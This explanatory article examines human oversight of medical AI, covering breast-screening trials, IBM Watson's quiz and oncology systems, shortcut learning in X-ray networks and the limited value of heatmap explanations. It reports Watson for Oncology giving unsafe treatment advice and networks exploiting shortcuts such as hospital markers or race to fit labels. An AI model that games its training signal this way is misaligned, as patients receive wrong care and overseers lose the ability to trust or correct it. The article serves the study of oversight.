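# Human control of high-stakes AI decisions: medical diagnosis and systems that outperform their overseers

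## What it means to keep a doctor in the decision

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person checks what an AI system proposes for a patient and can change the answer or stop the system. Most of these systems are learned models, which developers build by fitting a program to many past cases, such as X-ray images with known diagnoses, so that it can produce an answer for a new case. Some analyze scans. Others are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in text, and people consult them about symptoms and treatments. People usually expect a doctor to approve the answer before anyone acts on it.

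*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines oversight as designated people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when they see a risk, and calls it effective only to the extent that harm becomes less likely or less severe. A doctor's signature under an AI report does not meet that standard by itself.

Better AI has made it less obvious that doctors should be part of medical decisions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) starts from the finding that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks are only part of medical practice. Whether a doctor still adds something depends on the doctor's role. Breast screening is a good setting in which to examine this, because screening services take large numbers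 of women through the same fixed steps and later learn which of them had cancer.

### From image to outcome

In the German screening programme, a radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for ultrasound, MRI or other tests, and some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through these steps at 12 sites. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

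An AI model scores each image before a doctor reads it, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious. A person can therefore step in before any doctor has opened the image. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in Aberdeen for which the vendor had fixed four thresholds in advance. The screening service used one of them live for every woman whose images the system read.

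When reading the images, the radiologist acts as a reviewer, who can accept, change or reject the AI's output. Services differ in what they let the reviewer see. The German software tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious exams, it showed nothing at first, and the radiologist read the images unaided. If the radiologist judged them "unsuspicious", the software showed an alert with the region marked, which the radiologist could accept or reject. Rejecting the alert is an override, which means the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's.

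MASAI was a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read an exam, and the software marked suspicious findings for them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that exams scoring 1 to 9 had one reader and those scoring 10, the top of the scale, had two.

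People control most of what follows. The conference can drop a suspicion, further imaging or a biopsy can refute it, and if the biopsy confirms cancer, the woman and her doctors choose a treatment. Several people can therefore correct a false alarm, but none of them gets the chance to correct a missed cancer, because the woman goes home. Doctors may later diagnose it as an interval cancer, one found after a normal screening exam and before the next round. By then it is too late to change her result, but a service that counts interval cancers can still move the threshold or withdraw the system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the result met the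 trial's standard for showing that AI support was not appreciably worse.

### Where the doctor stands

MASAI kept a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. The AI could reduce the number of readers from two to one but could not remove both.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital went further by including autonomous use, in which the system's decision takes effect for a patient without a person reviewing that case. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI strategy labelled 19,917 of 31,301 exams as normal with no human review and sent the other 11,384 to two radiologists, who read them with AI support. This cut the number of readings by 63.6%. All the exams also went through standard double reading for comparison. AuntMinnie's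 *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. Elías-Cabot and colleagues cautioned, in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, that a service needs additional quality checks if it removes the radiologist from so many exams.

A service can hand over the decision to recall women as well as the decision to clear them. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* also describes designs in which the algorithm recalls the women with the highest scores and no reader can reverse the recall.

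Having a human on the loop falls between these. The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Suppose the Spanish design held its all-clear letters for a day while a radiologist watched the list and could pull out any exam that looked odd. If the radiologist saw only weekly totals instead, there would still be a human on the loop, but nobody would have reviewed any particular woman's exam, so for her this would be autonomous use. The labels overlap, and which one applies matters less to a patient than whether anyone could still have changed her result before it took effect.

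### Counting the errors

Two measures describe how often a test or a reader goes wrong. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Suppose that 10,000 women come for screening, that 60 of them have cancer, and that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
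|---|---|---|
| 60 women with cancer | 48 | 12 |
| 9,940 women without cancer | about 149 | about 9,791 |

The test finds 48 cancers, misses 12 and raises about 149 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the 197 women it flags have cancer, even though it correctly clears 98.5% of healthy women, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since a program that cleared every woman would be right 99.4% of the time without finding any cancers.

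These invented figures are close to real ones. In MASAI, Gommers and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, at a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. At 73.8% sensitivity, screening would find about 44 of the 60 invented cancers, so AI support would detect cancer in roughly four more women per 10,000 without increasing false alarms.

There is usually a trade-off between missing cancers and raising false alarms. In the invented case, a change of one percentage point in specificity affects 99 healthy women, while the same change in sensitivity affects less than one woman with cancer. Whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgement about how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found.

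Sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without its follow-up period. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past British exams. Its sensitivity was 54.1% when they counted every cancer found within 39 months, but 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had caught.

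### What the doctor is for

The most familiar reason for keeping a doctor is that doctors catch the machine's errors. The German study shows how often this happened. Among the women whose exams were read with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 exams as normal. Radiologists nevertheless sent 8,032 of these to a conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers. That is 20 women whom an autonomous system would have sent home, at a price of about 95 recalls for each. Traffic in the other direction was heavier. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts about exams they had just judged unsuspicious, and these led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers, fewer than three recalls per cancer. (In some of these cases the other reader might have found the cancer anyway.)

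Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read them. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the group without AI. The radiologists had chosen when to use the AI, so both comparisons rest on statistical adjustment. The argument for keeping a doctor to catch the AI's errors assumes that the doctor can recognise them, looks hard enough to do so, and does not overturn more correct answers than wrong ones. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading an exam tagged normal and 30 seconds reading one without a tag.

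A doctor may also have information that the model lacks. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues had radiologists review 1,345 exams that the AI had flagged for recall but routine double reading had not. The radiologists recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and overruled the AI on the other 1,290 exams. In more than half of those cases, they did so because the exam showed no notable change from earlier mammograms. In others, the suspicious area was a surgical scar, or doctors had already investigated it and found no cancer. No one yet knows how many of these overrides were right, because the three-year follow-up is still to come.

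This reason assumes that the model cannot get the extra information. Old images and operation notes are on file, so a developer can give them to a model. A developer cannot supply what the patient has never told anyone, but a conversation may bring it out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) lists the ability to draw out a patient's circumstances and goals as one difference between a clinician and an algorithm, but presents this as a hypothesis that no direct comparison has established. That ability does not help when the doctor sees only the images.

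A diagnosis does not settle every treatment choice. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, the physician Andrew Parsons describes two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. They can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the tumour only if it grows. Parsons cites a study of more than 82,000 such men in which fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years whichever option they chose, although it spread about twice as often in those who waited. One of the two men is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and has seen radiation leave a friend diminished. Monitoring is the better choice for him. An AI that gave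 both men the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them, even if its statistics were accurate.

This assumes that the doctor finds out what the patient wants and does not substitute their own preference. In Parsons' example, the doctor has treated the man with heart failure for years, but a radiologist working through a list of mammograms does not know the women. The threshold for flagging a mammogram sets the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, and it is the same for everyone. If patients' wishes are the reason for keeping a doctor, the doctor is needed more for the treatment decision than for reading the mammogram.

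A doctor can also answer for what was decided. Sánchez writes that a decision can be traced to an identified, licensed clinician, while responsibility for an algorithm is spread across its developers, the institutions that deploy it and its users. A woman who doubts her all-clear can ask a doctor for reasons and demand a second look. Legal duties aside, this accountability is only worth something if the doctor could have decided differently; otherwise the doctor is there mainly to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. For control to be real, they say, the relevant signs must be available, the reviewer must be able to notice and interpret them, and there must be an intervention that the reviewer has the authority, skill and time to carry out.

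The last reason is that one model may read for a whole region, so a repeated fault can harm far more patients than one radiologist's bad habit. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London screening services without letting its answers affect care. With thresholds set on data from 2016, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other in 2023, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the cases a system now receives differ from those it was trained or tested on. After about two weeks, the researchers saw the totals and changed the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

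A radiologist reviewing one exam at a time could not easily have diagnosed that fault, because each extra alarm looks like an ordinary false alarm. Stopping it requires someone who sees the totals and has the power to act on them. Even the totals can mislead, since Kelly and colleagues found so much variation from week to week that drift was hard to detect. Gaube and colleagues call this work systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs. In one of their examples, a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. A hospital can have a doctor approve every case without having anyone responsible for systemic oversight.

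### Two meanings of "superhuman"

Much of the case for or against keeping a doctor in the decision depends on whether the AI is better than the doctor. Calling a system "superhuman" can mean either that it scores better on average than doctors on a measured task or that it gives answers doctors cannot check.

Google's mammography system arguably outperforms human readers on average. In the British data, its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, though its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the AI, the mixed pair found 231 cancers that the human pair had missed, but missed 40 that the human pair had found. In each of those 40 cases, a doctor would have been right to disagree with the system, even though it is better overall.

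Doctors may still be able to check the answers of a system that is more accurate than they are on average. People overlook misprints that they recognise at once when someone points to them, and the German alerts worked similarly. Radiologists looked again at the marked regions of exams they had passed over, and accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The software may have been more sensitive than the radiologists on those exams, but they could still examine the evidence and judge it for themselves.

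Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, come closer to the other meaning. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with such cancers. In 82 of the women, radiologists found no visible abnormality even in retrospect. An AI system gave every image a score and a risk category. If an image with no visible abnormality gets a high score, a doctor who looks at it finds nothing to confirm or refute the warning.

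A marked region does not always help the doctor. Google's system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in the British data. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these, but the lesion itself in only 58%. A careful doctor who inspected the wrong spot and found nothing could reasonably reject a correct warning.

An answer that nobody can check may still be wrong. A high score on a clean-looking image may reflect an early tumour or a quirk of the X-ray machine, and the doctor cannot tell which from the image alone. To judge the score, the doctor needs a different test, such as magnetic resonance imaging, or the system's record on earlier patients, which takes years of follow-up to collect.

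## IBM's Watson and the difficulty of controlling learned systems

How far people can inspect and correct an AI system depends on what its developers wrote by hand and what the system learned from data. IBM's Watson is a good example because its engineers published the design. In 2011 Watson beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, and IBM later sold an adviser on cancer treatment under the same name. The engineers' papers describe a more modest system than the one many people imagined, which had read a vast library and built its own model of the world from it. The cancer adviser learned even less for itself.

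### How Watson answered a quiz question

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how IBM's Watson played *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants race to name what a clue describes. One of the paper's clues is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". A wrong answer costs money, so contestants also have to judge whether to answer at all. Watson did both within a few seconds and without access to the web.

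The program first searched the clue for words that showed what kind of answer it called for, such as a city or a chess move. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and drew several hundred candidate answers from the results. The engineers had it generate this many because later stages could not add a correct answer that was missing. For about 85% of clues, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

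For each remaining candidate, the program searched for more evidence, such as passages containing both the candidate and the words of the clue. One such passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. A scorer that counted shared words could hardly separate Ford from Nixon, since both names appear in the same sentence. Another compared the grammar of the clue with that of the passage and gave Nixon the better score because he received the pardon. Others checked dates or geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

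The last step turned all these scores into one number. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the formula, which belongs to a standard method called logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ))

Each x is one of the candidate's scores, each w is the weight of that score, and b is a constant. The resulting confidence lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest value comes first. To find the weights, the engineers used about 25,000 old questions with known answers. From these they got 5.7 million question-and-candidate pairs, each with 550 scores and a label of right or wrong. The training procedure chose the weights that fitted the labels best.

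Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two scores, word matching with a weight of 2 and grammar with a weight of 4, and that b is −4. Nixon scores 0.9 for both, while Ford scores 0.9 for word matching and 0.1 for grammar. Nixon's total is −4 + 1.8 + 3.6 = 1.4, which gives a confidence of 0.80. Ford's total is −1.8, which gives 0.14. If the threshold for answering is 0.5, the program presses the buzzer and answers "Nixon". In tests before the televised match, Ferrucci and colleagues had Watson answer the 70% of clues on which its confidence was highest, and it got about 85% of them right.

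The real system applied such formulas in seven phases, with different weights for different kinds of question. Gondek and colleagues also tried neural networks and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

Watson learned how much weight to give each test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* likewise describes a system that learned which of its modules work best for a given question and its evidence. Engineers designed the architecture and many of the tests, and people wrote the texts and compiled the databases that the program searched. The claim about a model of the world has some basis, because nobody set the weights by hand and some of the scorers reasoned about time and place. But a program that rejects Thoreau because an engineer gave it a date check has not worked out for itself that people take jobs only while they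 are alive.

This design left the engineers a good deal of control. They could read a weight, remove a scorer and measure the result. For a clue about which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores were higher for Bolivia, because news reports often mentioned a border dispute. The engineers could display the groups of scores side by side and see that geography, supporting passages and source reliability put Argentina ahead.

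### From the quiz to cancer treatment

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York that the hospital's doctors would train Watson to help treat cancer. The resulting product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments based on a description of the patient. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the breast cancer module could draw on 270 attributes, including the tumour's characteristics, earlier treatments, other illnesses and how well the major organs worked. At a hospital in Florida, a nurse typed in the data and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The software returned a ranked list of treatments, with recommended options in green, options to consider in orange or yellow, and options it advised against in red. It also supplied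 journal articles about the treatments.

The New York doctors supplied the ranking. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer that STAT's reporters attended. Three oncologists, meeting with five IBM engineers, had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist objected that without evidence nobody could know which option to recommend, but they had to choose one before moving on to the next scenario.

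The reporters concluded that Watson's treatment advice rested entirely on this kind of training and not on its own insights into the data. The software did search the literature, but it used the articles to support recommendations it had already learned from its trainers. The training taught the system which treatments the New York doctors preferred and did not use patients' outcomes, such as how long they survived. Suwanvecho and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, emphasize the software's ability to process text more than the reporters do, but they also name the training cases as its source of ground truth.

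Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, found that Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only after the cancer had reached them. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Kang could see that the study did not fit these patients, but he could not find out what had produced the recommendation.

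Copying the preferences of experts had some justification. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the bias "very unapologetic" and argued that the hospital's experience with thousands of patients was the next best thing to randomised trials. A general doctor in a small hospital might well do better by following the habits of a leading cancer centre. But a system trained this way cannot detect when its trainers' favourite treatment is the wrong one.

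### The internal documents

The reporters' second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018), drew on slides that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented to colleagues in the summer of 2017. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

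Norden blamed the training above all. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, or patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed. Meanwhile, an IBM executive was telling audiences that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's historical patient data.

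One slide described a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The drug's label prominently warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the case was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received the advice.

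IBM answered that it had improved the product using client feedback and had issued 11 software releases in the previous year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. According to HealthExec, IBM also called the report an out-of-date snapshot. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases, saying that its doctors had started with historical ones in 2014, but that treatment standards change so fast that old records often show care no good doctor would now give. This is a reasonable argument for using invented cases, but it does not explain why there were so few, or why so few doctors wrote them.

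Nobody reported that a patient had been harmed. STAT wrote only that the documents did not mention any harm to patients, but *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) stated that no patients were harmed. The documents cannot support that claim, because establishing it would have required tracking the patients whose doctors took Watson's advice. By the time of the 2017 investigation, IBM had published no study of Watson's effects on patients.

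An oncologist would probably have caught the bevacizumab error, since the warning is on the drug's label. But IBM also promoted Watson as a way to help places without oncologists. Doctors at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the manager of a partner hospital's Watson programme.

### Agreement with doctors as evidence

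IBM's main evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's recommendation matched the doctors'. Hospitals reported concordance as high as 96% for some cancers, but *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) reports rates of about 40% in several South Korean pilots. Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested Watson on 31 virtual patients. Its advice matched Danish best practice for about a third, was somewhat similar for another third and was completely different for the rest. The hospital did not buy the system.

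Part of this variation arose because hospitals differ in how they treat patients, so a single set of recommendations could not match them all. The Danish oncologists thought that Watson relied too heavily on American studies, some of which they considered biased. South Korean researchers found that their national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

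Concordance rates also depended on how researchers ran the studies. An Indian hospital reported 93% concordance for breast cancer. Tupasela and Di Nucci cite a critique by the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, who pointed out that the study had excluded many patients and had calculated the rate twice, which gave the oncologists a chance to change their choice of treatment. Hospitals also tested different versions of the software and entered different amounts of information, 17 data points per patient in Denmark and 13 in another study. In his slides, Norden judged IBM's own concordance studies more harshly, saying they had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

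Even a flawless concordance study could not show a hospital whether an AI would improve its care or make it worse. Suppose that doctors choose the right treatment for 80 of 100 patients and that the AI agrees with them on 90. The AI is right for 90 patients if it is right in all ten disagreements, but for only 70 if the doctors are right in all ten. The concordance rate is 90% in both cases. Researchers also need to know who was right when the two disagreed, which means following patients' outcomes or at least asking someone to judge the answers without knowing which came from the machine.

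Suwanvecho and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations with the treatments that patients with breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer had received at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The treating doctors had not seen Watson's advice. Where the two treatments differed, a panel of oncologists judged them without knowing which one Watson had recommended.

| Panel's verdict | Pairs (of 313) |
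|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the hospital's acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Strict concordance was therefore 53%, but the panel found Watson's option acceptable in 72 of the 147 pairs that differed, so about half of the disagreements were not errors by Watson. In 19 of those 72 pairs, only Watson's option was acceptable, and a doctor who had seen it might have chosen better. In another 47 pairs, more than twice as many, only the doctor's option was acceptable. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where only the doctor's option was acceptable in 19 pairs and only Watson's in 4.

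The panel's notes also show how much depends on the individual patient. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, Watson recommended two chemotherapy drugs plus bevacizumab, and the panel preferred this to the palliative radiation the patient had received. For another patient at the same stage, the panel rejected this combination because of the risk of bleeding and the cost.

This was a better test than concordance, but it still measured agreement with doctors. The panel came from the same hospital and defined "acceptable" as following that hospital's practice, which gave the treating doctors an advantage. The researchers left out recommended treatments that were unavailable in Thailand, which helped Watson. Nobody reviewed the 166 identical pairs, although the treatment in an identical pair can be wrong. In one case of rectal cancer where the treatments differed slightly, the panel found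 both out of date.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved a separate Watson project after spending more than $60 million, and its former leader said that teaching a machine to read medical records had proved much harder than anyone expected. IBM eventually gave up the business. Citeline's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses* reports that in 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners took over Watson Health's data and analytics assets and named the new company Merative.

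### Networks that find their own features

The systems that read mammograms and other scans today work differently from either Watson. Most are neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations to produce a score. Developers supply images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the training procedure adjusts millions of weights until the scores fit the labels. Engineers don't specify which features to look for, such as a shadow on the lung. The network learns whatever patterns in the pixels help to predict the label, whether or not a doctor would consider them relevant.

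John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be in their 2018 paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, against about 1% of the others, so an image's source was a strong clue to its label. A network they trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of images. It could use, among other things, the small metal marker that technicians place in the field of view to show left and right.

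The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.93 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

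The Indiana images might have been harder, so that drop alone would not prove that the network had used the hospital as a clue. Zech and colleagues therefore changed the mix of training images. When the two training hospitals had the same share of pneumonia cases, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

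Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what the developers want the system to recognise. A metal marker is visible, so a radiologist who knew of the problem could look for it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues found a feature that doctors cannot see. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. On chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including body mass index and breast density, but each predicted race poorly. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

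A network that can detect race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease, but training can lead it to do so if the labels differ between groups. Suppose doctors at one hospital have missed more disease in Black patients than in white patients. A network that lowers its scores for Black patients will then match the hospital's labels better, so its measured accuracy will rise. A radiologist reviewing an image with subtle signs of disease will see the low score but nothing to show that the patient's race contributed to it.

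Newer, larger models still have this problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models trained on X-rays paired with their written reports. These models missed disease more often in marginalised groups than in others, and the gaps were larger than those of radiologists. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues gave leading general-purpose models medical test questions that came with an image, then removed the image. The models often still chose the correct answer. They must have relied on the wording of the question, the answer options or something they had memorised, so a high score on such a test is weaker evidence that a model can read scans than it appears to be.

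### Why such systems are hard to correct

An inspector can check whether a hand-written program contains a rule that forbids bevacizumab for a bleeding patient. Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from hundreds of example cases, so the practical way to find out how it treated bleeding patients was to enter one and look at the answer. Its trainers may not have thought of a case that combined lung cancer with severe bleeding, but this can't be determined from Norden's slides. Neural networks are even harder to inspect, because a single weight in an image network has no meaning that anyone can look up, whereas each of the quiz system's 550 scores had a known purpose. Methods for recovering the reasons for a network's output afterwards have had mixed success.

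Developers therefore depend on tests, and the usual test is bad at finding shortcuts. They set aside a random sample of their images before training and measure performance on it. If the metal marker predicts pneumonia in the training images, it also predicts pneumonia in the sample, so the network does well on both. A larger sample from the same hospitals only makes the misleading result more precise. Concordance studies at hospitals that shared the New York doctors' habits had a similar weakness, because they compared Watson with doctors who would have made the same choices as its trainers.

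Distribution shift, a change in the cases a system sees, matters so much for safety because it exposes the shortcut. A new X-ray machine can alter the images, a disease may become more or less common, or the right answer for the same patient may change. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said that the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week after a conference presentation. Every recommendation that Watson had learned under the old guidelines was then suspect.

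Distribution shift had also affected the quiz system, but harmlessly. In 2008 it answered more than half of *Jeopardy!* questions correctly, but only about 35% of the questions in TREC, a series of research competitions with simpler wording. After the engineers added components for the new questions and retrained the ranking, accuracy on TREC rose above 60%. They could do this because they knew the questions had changed and they had the correct answers. A hospital may not notice that its patients or machines have changed, and the correct answers may arrive years later. Testing at another hospital helps, as it did in Indiana, but only if the shortcut fails there. If technicians everywhere put the same kind of marker on the same kind of patient, a network that relies on the marker will pass the test at every hospital.

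A fault can be hard to repair even after engineers find it. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, partly because the effect of any one algorithm changed as they added others. A repair can also cause new errors. One step merged different names for the same answer, which let Watson combine the evidence for "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", but it sometimes merged answers that were not the same. If it merged the president with John F. Kennedy International Airport and kept the airport's name, a correct answer became a wrong one. The engineers reduced these errors by ranking the answers before merging them and keeping the higher-ranked name.

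Developers cannot simply delete the part of a network that causes the problem. Cropping out the metal marker leaves other traces of the hospital, such as the contrast of the image, and Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any part of the image that carried the information about race. Developers can instead change the training to penalise differences in error rates between groups. Haoran Zhang, Natalie Dullerud and colleagues tried this in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) and found that the methods that narrowed the gaps between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues closed the gaps on data like the training data. But when they tested the corrected models on images from other hospitals, the models that had been fairest on the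 original data were often no longer the fairest.

A corrected system therefore needs new tests, including on cases that the old version got right. The doctors who review its answers also have to adjust. After an update, a radiologist who has learned over a year which kinds of alarm to distrust may find that different kinds are now unreliable.

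## Explanations and what can be seen inside a model

Reviewers might control a learned system better if they could see why it gave an answer. For example, a radiologist could dismiss a pneumonia result after learning that the network had based it on a metal marker in the X-ray. This only works if the explanation reflects what the network computed and the reviewer can tell a good reason from a bad one. An explanation that makes reviewers more confident in right and wrong answers alike gives them no extra control.

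### Heatmaps

Developers of imaging systems often supply a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the network's score. One method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. The resulting map tends to be speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad repeats the calculation on many copies of the image with random noise added and averages the maps.

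A heatmap shows which areas of an image the network was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. Colour over the heart might mean that the network responded to the heart's size, to a pacemaker or to a smudge. The doctor has to guess which, and a doctor who already suspects heart failure may take the map as confirmation.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether image explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without AI and gave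 a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six more came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. At random, 226 of the clinicians also got explanations and 231 did not. Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
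| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations reduced that loss by only about 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The true benefit might be as large as 7.2 points, but even then clinicians would have been more accurate without the AI.

The explanations did show that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, may also have contributed. The participants were not radiologists, who might have recognized more easily that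 bone density is unrelated to pneumonia.

Later research has not found much more benefit. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again.

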